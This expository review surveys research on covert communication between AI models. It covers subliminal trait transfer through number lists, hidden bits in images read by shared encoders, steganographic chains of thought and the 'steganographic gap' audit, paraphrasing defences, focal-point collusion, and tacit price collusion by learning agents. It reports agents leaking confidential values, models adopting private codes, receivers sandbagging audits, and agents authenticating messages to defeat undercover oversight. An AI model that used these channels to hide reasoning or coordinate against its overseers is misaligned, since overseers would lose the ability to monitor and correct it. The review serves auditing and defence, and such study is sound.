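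Reading the data does little to reveal the signal. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (Hadley and Gultepe, 2026) reports that Cloud's team asked other language models to judge the numbers and also put the numbers in models' prompts, but neither test revealed the trait. Hadley and Gultepe tested whether the numbers reflect a faint association, such as a cat-loving teacher writing more nines because cats are said to have nine lives. If so, adding random noise to the model's weights should blur the association and weaken the effect. Instead, when they used the same noisy copy as teacher and student, the effect became 1.9 times stronger in one model and 1.3 times stronger in another. This suggests that the signal depends at least partly on accidental connections in the weights, which the student shares. Numbers from a tiger-loving teacher therefore need not resemble those from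 a lion-loving one, so an auditor cannot rely on comparing new data with known examples.

### Why a shared starting point helps

Cloud and colleagues also proved that if the student and teacher start from the same weights, training the student to copy the teacher's outputs moves it in the teacher's direction, provided the training steps are small. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) analyzes the mechanism in more detail.

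Suppose that acquiring the trait changed the teacher's weights by a small amount Δ. Let J be the table of derivatives showing how each weight affects the model's outputs on some unrelated input. On that input, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by approximately JΔ. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by

δ = η JᵀJΔ

where η is the size of the step. Multiplying the two changes together shows whether they point the same way:

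Δ · δ = η |JΔ|² ≥ 0

A square cannot be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher. If the teacher acquired its trait in a single training step that reduced its error on some task, then to a first approximation the student's step cannot increase the student's own error on that task, even though the student has never seen it.

A model with two weights, a and b, shows how this works. Both weights start at zero, the model writes the number a + b, and its fondness for owls is a. Training on owls raises the teacher's a to 1, so it writes 1. A student that starts from the same weights and learns to write 1 raises both to 0.5, so it also acquires half of the teacher's fondness for owls. If the student wrote b − a instead, learning to write 1 would lower a to −0.5. The derivatives in a large network depend on its current weights, so a student with different starting weights may not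 move towards the teacher.

The theorem does not establish how strong the effect will be. The effect is zero if the teacher's new trait does not change its outputs on the training inputs. The theorem also covers only one training step, while ordinary training takes many. Li and colleagues tested the idea on a network that recognizes handwritten digits. Besides its ten outputs for the digits, the network had extra outputs that nobody trained. These still changed when the teacher learned to read digits, because all the outputs share the network's earlier layers. A student trained only to match the extra outputs on random noise could recognize digits much better than chance, but only if it started from the teacher's initial weights.

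Extra outputs on freely chosen inputs reveal a lot about a teacher. Zhang and Chen (2026) also tested a narrower channel in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*. They trained a teacher to confuse pictures of trousers and sandals, then trained students to copy only its outputs for digits. A small, simple network acquired 41% of the teacher's confusion rate, while two convolutional networks, a type common in image recognition, acquired almost none. How much a student picks up from its teacher therefore depends on the network's design and on which outputs the student copies, even when both models start from the same weights.

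### How similar the models must be

Cloud's team found no transfer between models with independent starting weights. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, looked more closely, using small models whose starting weights and training data they could vary. They compared students of animal-loving teachers with control students that had trained on numbers from an unbiased model. The gains below are increases in the probability of naming the teacher's animal, among students that exceeded every control:

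| Teacher and student | Students above every control | Their median gain |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Same starting weights, different order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Different starting weights, same order | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Pythia models of different sizes | 18% | 1.9 points |
| A Pythia model and an OLMo model, with different architectures | 14% | 2.5 points |

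Subliminal learning is far weaker when the teacher and student don't share a starting model, but it can still occur. Some of the strongest transfer between different Pythia models came after so much training that the student model's general language ability declined.

These experiments also contradict part of Nief and colleagues' explanation. They attributed subliminal learning to LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original weights fixed, because the effect disappeared when they trained every weight. Tang and colleagues trained every weight in a Pythia model and still observed the effect.

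Part of the signal may lie in how often each number occurs. Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones that occurred at the same frequencies, which destroyed any pattern in their order. The new lists kept 40% to 92% of the effect in Pythia models, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo models. In earlier work on larger chat models, shuffling the numbers across replies removed most of the effect. An auditor with an unbiased copy of the teacher could therefore notice a change in frequencies, but would not know which trait it represented. In some models, most of the signal would not be in the frequencies.

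Developers increasingly use another training method, in which the student writes the text and learns from the probabilities the teacher assigns to each possible next token. With this method, a preference for bears transferred in 26 of 30 pairings of different models. Much of the transfer came from the probabilities of animal names, and it dropped sharply when the researchers excluded those names from the training signal. A monitor that read only the text would have missed this because the text did not contain the names.

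### Checking the student instead of the data

The trait is easier to find in the trained student. In *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026), Amjith, Hamidieh and colleagues took models that process both text and images and trained them on lists of numbers. In 53 of 56 students, the internal representations of unrelated pictures moved towards those of pictures showing the teacher's favourite thing. When the researchers used a student whose teacher favoured cats to interpret prompts for an image generator, the generator drew more cats.

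The student models learned the topic better than the teacher's attitude toward it. When asked which animal they loved, students of a cat-loving teacher named cats in 42% of their answers, and students of a cat-hating teacher named cats in 39%. The original model named cats in 8%.

Amjith and colleagues identified nearly every student's trait by comparing the student's weights with the original model's and finding the words that the change favoured. This worked even for traits that had no visible effect on generated images. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) proposes comparing the weight changes from many datasets written by one teacher. Averaging the changes should cancel the parts specific to each dataset and leave the trait, if the teacher writes it into all of them in a similar way. Both methods need access to the weights and can detect the trait only after the student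 has learned it, but a developer could use them before releasing the student.

### Images that carry a message for a shared encoder

Two models can also share a component without being copies of each other. Agents that exchange pictures may use the same image encoder, a network that converts an image into a compact set of numbers and can convert those numbers back into an image. In *When Do Covert Channels Emerge?*, Ge-Wang, Yang and Nagar tested whether pictures can carry information that only agents with a suitable encoder can read. They inserted the messages with a fixed procedure and trained no model to do it, so their results concern what a shared encoder makes possible, not whether agents would discover how to do this.

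A receiver with the same encoder as the sender recovered more than 97% of the bits across three image collections and three encoders. Messages also passed between different but compatible versions of an encoder with 99% to 100% success. Stronger signals survived compression, screenshots and resizing by social media sites, so a defender cannot rely on routine processing to remove them.

The researchers tested seven detectors with different levels of access. They scored each one by AUC, the probability that it rates a randomly chosen altered image as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1. Detectors that saw only the pixels reached 0.61, while those that had a reference to compare the image with reached 1.00. A detector's access affected its score much more than the details of the alteration did.

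A reference is easy to obtain if an agent is only supposed to forward a photograph that the operator has stored. When an agent creates a new picture, there may be no original to compare it with. The checks for stolen weights also depended on a reference, in their case a trusted copy of the model and a record of its random seeds. Ge-Wang and colleagues argue that anyone making a claim about the safety of agents that process images should specify what the monitor can access. They also want researchers to report a monitor's performance at the alarm threshold it would use in practice, not just an average over all thresholds.

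### A code book in the weights

With subliminal learning and shared encoders, the models' weights serve as the code book that defines what each signal means. Nobody has to exchange it secretly, because anyone who downloads the same model has it.

Capacity is still an upper limit here, but it can be too high to offer any protection. Amjith and colleagues trained each student on 100,000 lists of ten two-digit numbers, which could carry up to

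100,000 × 10 × log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 million bits

The teacher had one of 35 traits, and identifying which one takes only log₂ 35, or about 5.1 bits. No practical limit on the data would keep out so little information.

How much of a signal gets through depends on both models. Tang and colleagues took versions of a model from different points in its initial training and used each as both teacher and student. Some were effective teachers but poor students, while others were poor teachers but effective students. The researchers could explain 95% to 98% of the variation in transfer by multiplying one number for the teacher by another for the student, with a correction for how close together the two versions were in training. Swapping the roles of two different models could greatly change the result. A developer who finds that a model barely responds to its own signals therefore cannot assume that other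 models will ignore them.

A monitor therefore cannot measure the channel by inspecting the message alone, because whether a list of numbers carries a signal depends on the student that receives it. The monitor may also lack the weights it would need to test this. *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations* (2026) considers agents that belong to different owners and assumes that the monitor cannot read the weights or private prompts of agents it does not operate. The monitor must still perform the statistical test in Cachin's version of the prisoners' problem, but without the information that a code might depend on.

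Models at both ends of a channel can also develop their own codes. In *Investigating the Development of Task-Oriented Communication in Vision-Language Models* (2026), researchers instructed agents to develop a covert language and had another model, which was not told about the language, act as an overseer. The overseer could not understand the languages, but agents with similar architectures could partly work out each other's, even when they had developed them separately. In *Despite Instructions* (2026), Dineen, Ren and colleagues found that frontier agents told to keep a value confidential had also conveyed it through ordinary wording.

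### The steganographic gap

An auditor who cannot decode a message may still be able to measure how much it helps different readers. *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring* (Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues, 2026) proposes this approach mainly for the chain of thought, where a model may write notes that only it can use. Cachin's test requires the distribution of innocent messages, which nobody has for a model's reasoning, because collecting innocent examples would require already knowing which ones hide something.

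Their measure is based on usable information. Mutual information ignores how hard a message is to decode. A message in French may contain plenty of information, but it is useless to someone who reads only English. To account for this, let Y be the correct answer to a question the auditor chooses, X the background that everyone can see and Z the message. Let V be the set of methods that a given reader could use to produce an answer, which depends on its abilities and any code it knows. U_V is the best average score that any of these methods can achieve. The usable information in the message is the improvement in that score:

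I_V(Z → Y | X) = U_V(Y | X, Z) − U_V(Y | X)

The auditor compares the suspected receiver with a sentinel, a trusted model of similar ability that does not know the code. The steganographic gap is the receiver's usable information minus the sentinel's:

Gap = I_receiver − I_sentinel

Dividing the gap by I_receiver gives the normalized gap, which is the fraction of the receiver's benefit that the sentinel could not obtain.

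Suppose the receiver and the sentinel must each say whether a coin shows heads or tails after a series of flips. Without the message, both are right 50% of the time. With it, the receiver is right 90% of the time and the sentinel 60%. The message raises the receiver's accuracy by 40 points and the sentinel's by 10, so the gap is 30 points and the normalized gap is 0.75. If both models reached 90%, the gap would be zero, even if the message looked strange.

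The auditor must be able to intercept the message, replay it to both models, and test their responses safely, for example in a sandbox. The hidden content must also affect the answer during the test. A chain of thought generally meets these conditions. Subliminal learning does not, because the numbers affect a model only after it trains on them. An auditor would have to train a receiver and a sentinel on the data and compare the results, much as Tang and colleagues compared students built from the teacher's own model with students built from other models.

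The classical theory is a special case in which the only question is whether a message hides anything, and Anwar and colleagues assume the receiver always knows the answer. The normalized gap is then 1 − TV, where TV is the total variation distance, the most that the probability of any event can differ between innocent messages and messages that hide something. A perfectly secure system has a TV of zero, so its gap is 1, the maximum. For a system that is ε-secure in Cachin's sense with ε at 0.1 bits, the normalized gap is at least 0.81. The better a message is hidden from the sentinel, the larger the gap, provided the auditor can observe how the receiver uses the message.

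### Testing the gap on known codes

Current models have only limited ability to hide their reasoning, so Anwar and colleagues created examples in which they knew what was hidden. In the simplest test, they enciphered part of a reasoning trace before showing it to the sentinel, while the receiver saw the original. When the sentinel and receiver were the same model, the normalized gap rose smoothly from 0 with nothing enciphered to 1 with everything enciphered. When the sentinel was a weaker model, the gap was negative if little of the trace was enciphered, because the sentinel needed help with the questions and so benefited more from the trace than the receiver did.

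The researchers also trained models to reason about coin flips in code words. When the receiver used four code words and the sentinel knew none of them, the normalized gap was 0.92. When the sentinel knew two of the four, the gap fell to 0.29. When the receiver used only two code words and the sentinel knew neither, the gap was 0.70. The sentinel lacked two code words in both of the last two cases, yet the gaps differed, so an auditor has to measure the gap on the actual pair of models and cannot calculate it by comparing code books.

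In a further experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4.1 to write its reasoning in cipher while inserting a backdoor into a program. The auditor had to identify the secret input that would activate the backdoor. The gap widened with more training on the cipher, and it was smaller when the sentinel was another GPT-4.1 model than when it was the newer GPT-5. Models from the same family may share habits that help them decode each other's writing, though GPT-5's stricter safeguards might also explain the difference. If the first explanation is right, a sentinel from the receiver's own family would give a lower, more cautious estimate of how much is hidden, but it would also miss any code that the whole family can read.

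The choice of question can change the result. A cipher that leaves digits unchanged hides little from a sentinel that has to solve an arithmetic problem. When the researchers instead asked whether the same traces contained remarks about being evaluated, the gap grew sharply as they enciphered more of the words.

Longer reasoning also reduced the gap in the coin task by helping the sentinel work out the code words. An auditor who gives the sentinel too little time to reason will therefore overestimate how much is hidden.

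Some codes are readable by any capable reader. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarize loan applications where the loan decision depended on the applicant's nationality. The model was not allowed to mention nationality, so it learned to convey the decision through the tone of the summary. A sentinel could read the tone just as well, so there was no positive gap. According to Anwar and colleagues, the model in an earlier experiment by Farquhar and colleagues went through the same stage, but after much more training it switched to a private code that the original model could not read. An audit before the switch would have found nothing hidden.

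### Paraphrasing as a test

Anthropic has used paraphrasing to look for hidden reasoning. Its researchers collect reasoning traces from a trained model and have another model rewrite them. They then train one copy of the base model on the original traces and another on the rewritten ones. If the second copy performs worse, the rewriting may have removed hidden content that the trained model relied on.

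The test works only if the paraphrase destroys the code and keeps everything else. To check this, Anwar and colleagues trained a model to encode an applicant's nationality in loan summaries in six known ways and to read it back. Two of the ways used formatting, two used wording and two used the content itself. The model made the correct loan decision every time from the original summaries. Without the hidden information, a model could be correct only about 70% of the time.

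| Where the signal was | Accuracy after light rewriting | Accuracy after heavy rewriting | Gap before rewriting | Gap after heavy rewriting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formatting | 96% to 100% | 61% to 74% | 34 to 52 points | 8 to 13 points |
| Wording | 50% to 84% | 38% to 52% | 27 to 28 points | −32 to −21 points |
| Content | 100% | 95% to 100% | 28 to 48 points | 30 to 42 points |

Light rewriting, which used a version of Anthropic's instructions, completely removed only one of the six codes. Heavy rewriting worked better against codes based on formatting and wording, but it damaged 16% of the summaries. In one case it changed annual expenses to monthly expenses, a twelvefold error. The codes based on content survived both kinds of rewriting because they were part of the meaning.

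A paraphrasing test is therefore hard to interpret. Performance may stay the same because there was no code or because the code survived, and it may fall because the paraphrase removed a code or because it removed ordinary facts. The researchers planted these codes deliberately, but codes that arise during training may be less regular and easier to disrupt. Hadley and Gultepe also cite earlier work in which paraphrasing destroyed the signal behind subliminal learning.

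The gap was enough to detect all six codes before any rewriting, but its size was not always reliable. For one formatting code, the sentinel was right only 48% of the time because the summaries looked unlike those it had trained on. When the researchers had the sentinel first rewrite each summary in its own style, it was right 65% of the time. Much of the original 52-point gap therefore came from the sentinel's unfamiliarity with the style.

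Anwar and colleagues also used the gap to train a better paraphraser. They rewarded it for reducing the gap and penalized it if the receiver's answer changed, so it could not succeed by deleting useful information. On the coin task, the paraphraser learned to put the coded reasoning into words that the sentinel could use, which nearly eliminated the gap.

### What the gap can miss

A receiver that recognizes the audit could deliberately perform badly to make the message look less useful than it is. Anwar and colleagues suggest hiding the sentinel's identity or using several sentinels, so the receiver cannot tell how badly it needs to perform. Using sentinels of different strengths also helps with the opposite error, where a gap may appear only because the sentinel is less capable. If the gap persists with a very capable sentinel, hidden content becomes a more likely explanation.

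The gap also does not measure hidden information that is irrelevant to the auditor's question. A company might watermark its model's text to identify the source, and a classical detector might find the watermark. But the watermark would not help anyone solve a maths problem, so an auditor who asked only about the problem would measure no gap.

Anwar and colleagues prove two limits that better measurements cannot remove. The first concerns facts missing from the audit. Suppose a hidden bit encodes whether the answer Y equals another random bit W or its opposite. If the audit omits W, even a receiver that decodes the message learns nothing about Y, so the gap is zero. Once W is available, the receiver can work out Y exactly. An agent on the internet may encounter many facts that its auditors did not reproduce, including signs that nobody is testing it.

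The second limit is that, for any finite list of questions, some message has hidden content that is unrelated to all the answers but useful for another question. Asking more questions can uncover more kinds of hidden content, so Anwar and colleagues recommend a set based on specific threats, such as a backdoor or a leaked secret. A gap of zero on every question in the set would still not show that the message hides nothing else.

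## Collusion that needs one bit or none

Even if an auditor could prove that a message hides no more than one bit, it might not be safe, because one bit can answer a yes-or-no question. Schroeder de Witt bases his 2026 argument about "strategic confinement" on this. He argues that limiting a covert channel's capacity, which people usually do to limit the damage it can cause, does not guarantee that result when the sender and receiver can both work out which fact would do the most damage.

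### One bit on Lampson's bill

Schroeder de Witt starts with Lampson's bill, which a service program can use to pass the customer's data to the program's owner. Lampson proposed that the customer calculate the bill herself. Schroeder de Witt supposes that she can't, because the billing routine is part of an old proprietary program that she isn't allowed to see or run. She can tell whether the total is roughly plausible, but not whether it is exactly right. Her only remaining guarantee is that the leakage can't exceed the capacity of each bill multiplied by the number of bills.

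The argument requires some capacity to remain, and Schroeder de Witt holds that designers can reduce a channel's capacity but cannot bring it to zero while the system stays useful. A database that Moskowitz and Kang describe shows how much a reduction can slow ordinary work. A Low user's update goes through only if all the users who hold higher-level copies accept it, so one of them can signal a 1 by refusing and a 0 by accepting. The system can add noise by making users refuse at random. If 13 other users each refuse 30% of the time, the capacity falls from 1 bit per attempt to about 0.005. But even with no Trojan horse present, an ordinary update, which needs all 15 users to accept, then takes 211 attempts on average. The sender can still leak one bit by always accepting or always refusing. If it always accepts, a receiver that tries about 300 times has a 95% chance of seeing at least one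 update go through, and if it always refuses, none will.

The service and the owner must also share a sense of what matters. If both can reason and know how lending works, each can conclude that the owner would most like to know whether the customer is likely to default on a loan. Answers that stand out to everyone in this way are called focal points, or Schelling points after the economist Thomas Schelling. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two people who each name a number from 1 to 100 without communicating and win a prize only if they match. Only 100 of the 10,000 possible pairs win, yet people often succeed by choosing 1, 50 or 100.

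Finally, there has to be a single damaging fact that a short answer can convey. Because both parties already know the question, the bill only has to carry the answer, for instance through an odd or even last digit. They also have to agree on whether odd or even means "yes", which another focal point might or might not settle.

The Orange Book's guideline accepted covert channels slower than 0.1 bits per second. At that rate, a million-bit record takes about 116 days to leak, but a yes-or-no fact takes only 10 seconds. Gligor set his limit for encryption keys so that each key would expire before it had leaked. For a yes-or-no diagnosis that stays sensitive for ten years, the same reasoning gives a limit of about 3 × 10⁻⁹ bits per second, about 30 million times lower than the guideline's.

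Focal points save less time than one might expect. Suppose the parties share a numbered list of 1,000 questions, but neither knows which one the other would choose. The sender needs about 10 bits to name the question and 1 to answer it. At 10 seconds per bit, the leak takes about 110 seconds, compared with 10 if a focal point already identifies the question. Shared knowledge helps more because it can remove the need to agree on a list beforehand.

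### Whether models find the same focal points

Aharon and colleagues tested more than 20 language models on 28 multiple-choice questions that earlier researchers had put to about 50 people in Amsterdam and Nottingham. They measured agreement with the coordination index, the probability that two randomly chosen players give the same answer:

CI = Σ mⱼ(mⱼ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

where n is the number of players and mⱼ is the number who chose option j. If six of ten players choose one option and four choose another, the index is 42/90, or 0.47.

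When told to coordinate, a group of strong open-weight models did about as well as people on the Amsterdam questions but clearly worse on the Nottingham ones. The models tended to rely on cues such as an option's position and missed answers that stood out for cultural reasons. Asking them for the option most culturally relevant to humans closed the gap. More reasoning did not help, and one model often wrote an elaborate justification and then chose the first option in a randomly ordered list. Models from the same family agreed with each other more often than models in a mixed group did.

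These results make Schroeder de Witt's premise plausible, especially for agents that run on the same model. However, the models in this experiment chose from a short list of harmless options. It is harder to pick out the most damaging fact in a confidential record and guess that another agent would pick the same one.

### When a limit on leakage still limits harm

Schroeder de Witt accepts that a small capacity can support a conclusion about harm if the designer also establishes at least one of three things:

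- The sender is not strategic, so it has no reason to select the most damaging fact.
- The sender and receiver lack the shared knowledge they would need to single out the same harmful fact.
- The remaining capacity is below the entropy of the most harmful fact available to them.

Ordinary rate limits often meet the last condition when the harm is spread over many bits, as with stolen model weights. For a yes-or-no fact, the condition is too weak if taken literally. A channel that reverses one signal in ten has a capacity of 0.53 bits, which is less than the 1 bit of entropy in a fact that is equally likely to be true or false. Yet a single signal raises the receiver's accuracy from 50% to 90%. To keep accuracy to 55%, the designer would have to limit the total leak to about 0.007 bits.

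Rare facts cause a similar problem. If one customer in a hundred has a certain diagnosis, a service that marks only those customers' bills conveys the fact's full entropy, which averages just 0.08 bits per customer, but it reveals everyone who has the diagnosis. Schroeder de Witt also states a stricter requirement, that the channel carry almost no information about the harmful fact. He says that for a strategic sender this means removing the channel.

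### How much of the argument is new

Moskowitz and Kang proposed their small message criterion in 1994 because capacity is a poor measure of a channel's ability to leak short messages. A designer could use the criterion to forbid a leak of 1 bit in 10 seconds at 90% accuracy. But the designer has to know how short a dangerous message can be, and Schroeder de Witt says it can be as short as possible.

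Researchers in quantitative information flow, the study of how much a program's outputs reveal about its secrets, had also separated leakage from harm. Aarhus University's *Quantitative security* (2025), a set of course slides, reproduces an argument that Geoffrey Smith published in 2009. Smith proposed measuring a secret's vulnerability, the probability that an attacker guesses it correctly in one try. Before the attacker sees anything, this is the probability of the likeliest value:

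V(X) = max p(x)

After the attacker sees an output Y, it is the average of the new maximum over all possible outputs:

V(X|Y) = Σ p(y) max p(x|y)

The number of bits leaked is then log₂ of the ratio of the second to the first.

Smith's examples show how mutual information, the usual measure, can mislead. For a random 64-bit key, they work out as follows:

| What the program reveals | Mutual information | Chance of guessing the key in one try |
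|---|---|---|
| The whole key if its last three bits are zero, otherwise almost nothing | 8.2 bits | 1 in 8 |
| Always the last nine bits | 9 bits | 1 in 2⁵⁵ |
| Always everything except the last three bits | 61 bits | 1 in 8 |

Measured by mutual information, the program that always reveals nine bits of the key leaks slightly more than the one that sometimes reveals the whole key. In practice, the key is still safe with the first program, while the second reveals one key in eight.

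Vulnerability has its own blind spot, because it treats the first and last programs in the table as equally bad. An attacker with three guesses would prefer the last program, which gives a 3 in 8 chance of success. An attacker who suffers for a wrong guess would prefer the first, which makes it clear when the key is certain. Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2012), in *Measuring information leakage using generalized gain functions*, therefore let the analyst specify what the attacker wants. A gain function g(w, x) gives the value of making guess w when the secret is x, and the attacker chooses the guess with the highest expected gain:

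V_g = max Σ p(x) g(w, x)

where the maximum is over guesses w and the sum is over secrets x. The guess may concern part of a secret, or a property such as whether a customer is likely to default.

Chatzikokolakis (2013), in *Measuring Information Leakage using Gain Functions*, applies this to a database of 1,000 users with random 10-bit passwords and a program that reveals one randomly chosen user's password. How much the same leak helps an attacker depends on the attacker's goal. An attacker who needs the whole database has learned 10 of its 10,000 bits. One who wants a particular user's password has gained about 1 bit out of 10. One who will accept any user's password now has one for certain.

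Alvim and colleagues also proved their "Miracle" theorem, which makes leakage limits more useful than Schroeder de Witt's argument suggests. A channel's min-capacity is the most it can leak by Smith's measure, over all possible initial probabilities of the secrets. Min-capacity is never smaller than ordinary capacity. The theorem shows that a channel with a min-capacity of C bits can multiply an attacker's expected gain by at most 2^C, whatever the attacker's goal, provided that gains cannot be negative.

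One bit can therefore at most double an attacker's expected gain. Doubling the chance of guessing a 64-bit key leaves that chance negligible, but doubling the chance of guessing an evenly balanced yes-or-no fact raises it from 50% to certainty. In *Additive and multiplicative notions of leakage, and their capacities*, Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues give this as a reason to look at the difference in gain as well as the ratio. A limit on leakage still limits harm when the attacker starts with almost no chance, or when the total leak is a small fraction of a bit. With a total leak of 0.01 bits, for example, the expected gain can rise by at most 0.7%.

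Even searching for the most damaging fact has a precedent. In *An Operational Approach to Information Leakage via Generalized Gain Functions*, Kurri, Sankar and Kosut (2024) define a measure that takes the largest proportional increase in an attacker's gain over all randomized functions of the secret. Schroeder de Witt acknowledges earlier work on leaks and their usefulness, and does not claim to have discovered the underlying effect. He replies that in such models the analyst specifies what counts as a gain, while strategic agents may choose for themselves, using shared knowledge that the overseer lacks. His contribution is to apply the point to confinement, where designers had relied on capacity.

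Evaluators of trusted systems might dispute Schroeder de Witt's claim that a specified program has no reason to prefer a credit score to an arbitrary fragment of a customer's record, because they had always assumed a clever attacker. Whoever writes a Trojan horse can make it look for the credit score. The National Computer Security Center's guide, for example, describes an attacker who goes directly to a 64-bit key and ignores everything else on the machine.

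Schroeder de Witt does not answer this objection directly. He comes closest when he grants that the classical theory allowed for any code, and says what is new is that agents are free to use the remaining capacity for the most harmful fact. A clever Trojan horse writer has much of that freedom too. The remaining difference is how much planning the attack takes. Whoever writes a Trojan horse must decide in advance what to look for and give the receiver a matching code. An agent can decide after reading the record, and two agents might settle on the same code without any earlier contact. Evaluators could once assume that someone had prepared a leak in advance, but that assumption is no longer safe with agents.

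### High prices without a message

Two agents that can coordinate on a focal point may not need to exchange even one bit. Economists have studied this among sellers, who can keep prices high without discussing them, and call it tacit collusion.

Suppose two shops each earn $10 a day at a high price. One could undercut the other and earn $18 today, but a price war would follow, and each would earn $4 a day for five days. Undercutting gains $8 now and loses $30 later, so a patient shop keeps its price high. A shop that values each day's income at half the previous day's would count the later losses as $5.81 and undercut. Neither shop has to send a message, because each can see the other's price and expect the other to react to a cut.

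*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) showed that simple learning programs can discover this strategy. The programs used Q-learning, which estimates the long-term profit from each price and updates the estimate after every round. In the main version, two sellers chose among 15 prices and remembered only the prices from the previous round. They typically earned 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a perfect cartel would have made over competing sellers. When one seller cut its price, the other punished it for a limited time, and then both gradually returned to high prices. The result held when costs or demand differed between sellers, and when there were more than two sellers.

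*How language model agents reshape price competition* (Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues, 2026) studies a market much less favourable to collusion. The sellers offer identical goods, and the cheaper one gets every customer, so economic theory predicts prices close to cost. As a baseline, the researchers first paired seven standard learning programs in all 28 possible combinations, including each program with itself, and ran each pairing ten times for 10 million rounds. In 25 of the 28 pairings, prices ended in the competitive range. The clearest exception was a program called UCB paired with itself, where prices stayed at 0.93 on a scale from 0 (the cost of the goods) to 1 (the highest price allowed).

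The researchers then had language models set the prices. The outcome depended on how they had connected the models to the market:

| What the model received | What it produced | Prices when both sellers used this set-up |
|---|---|---|
| Raw history of the market, including the rival's prices | One price every round | Could stay well above the competitive level |
| Summary of past results, plus its own earlier plans and insights | A set of probabilities for different prices, updated every 25 rounds | Moved towards the competitive level |

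The instructions for the set-up with summaries did not tell the models to coordinate on high prices. The set-up with raw histories follows earlier experiments by Fish and colleagues, who found that language models could keep prices high when the sellers' goods differed. Bichler and colleagues show that this can also happen with identical goods. They suggest that models can easily establish and maintain a high-price convention when they see a rival's successive prices, while a model working from summaries lowers its price after a high price fails. In mixed markets, one model sometimes set a high price and the other learned to sell just below it. The first occasionally cut its price to win customers and then raised it again.

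*Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) cites a study of German petrol stations that found margins rose after both firms in a local duopoly adopted pricing software, but not after only one did. This fits the idea that the programs were responding to each other, although firms that adopt such software may differ in other ways.

### Nothing for a channel analysis to measure

In Kemmerer's shared resource matrix, setting a price would modify an attribute that rival sellers can reference. An analyst would label this flow "legal", since shops have to show their prices to customers and rivals are free to look. A search for steganography would also find nothing, because the sellers do not need to hide anything in the prices.

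Calculating the capacity would not help either. A seller with 15 prices to choose from could convey up to log₂ 15, or about 3.9 bits, per round. But once two sellers have settled on a constant high price, each price is perfectly predictable, so it has zero entropy and conveys no information. Customers still overpay, because the threat of a price war keeps the price high even if no price war occurs.

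Hiding rivals' prices from the agents, which might seem equivalent to closing the channel, does not reliably prevent collusion, though it helped in some versions of Bichler and colleagues' experiment. The UCB sellers learned only from their own profits and still kept prices near the maximum. In one mixed market, an agent that could not see its rival's prices still learned to sell just below them.

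A regulator can instead compare prices with costs, or with what competing sellers would charge, and intervene when the gap is large. Bichler and colleagues advise competition authorities to examine how a firm deploys its pricing agent, including the history the agent receives and the form of its output, because checking the model and its prompt alone would miss the differences they found. They avoid the term "algorithmic collusion" because collusion has a specific meaning in competition law. High prices can harm customers whether or not the sellers' conduct meets that legal definition.

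Other remedies make collusion less attractive to the sellers. In the example of the two shops, an impatient seller gains by undercutting. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) extends this point with a model in which high prices are harder to sustain when sellers differ in how much they value future profits. Economic theory and laboratory experiments indicate that collusion also becomes harder as the number of sellers grows, according to *Who Leads and Who Collects*. Authorities could help preserve differences between sellers by discouraging competitors from all adopting the same agent with the same settings, though Calvano's sellers still colluded when their costs or numbers varied. *Institutional AI* (2026) proposes governing agents in simulated markets through public rules. It builds on an experiment in which language models with persistent memory divided several product markets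 between them without communicating directly.

Schroeder de Witt recommends a similar change of approach for leaks of a single bit, asking designers to consider the agents' incentives and shared knowledge, though he says it is far from clear which tools could control that knowledge. Checking outcomes is easier. A regulator who suspects that a lender receives diagnoses through its bills could compare the loans it offers to similar customers with and without the diagnosis. A consistent difference would be evidence of a leak even if nobody could find the code, but it would appear only after the lender had turned some customers away.

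Schroeder de Witt also expects undercover tests, in which an overseer poses as a fellow conspirator, to stop working once agents can authenticate their messages. The agents on OpenAI's package repository began signing their messages within a week of starting the July message board.
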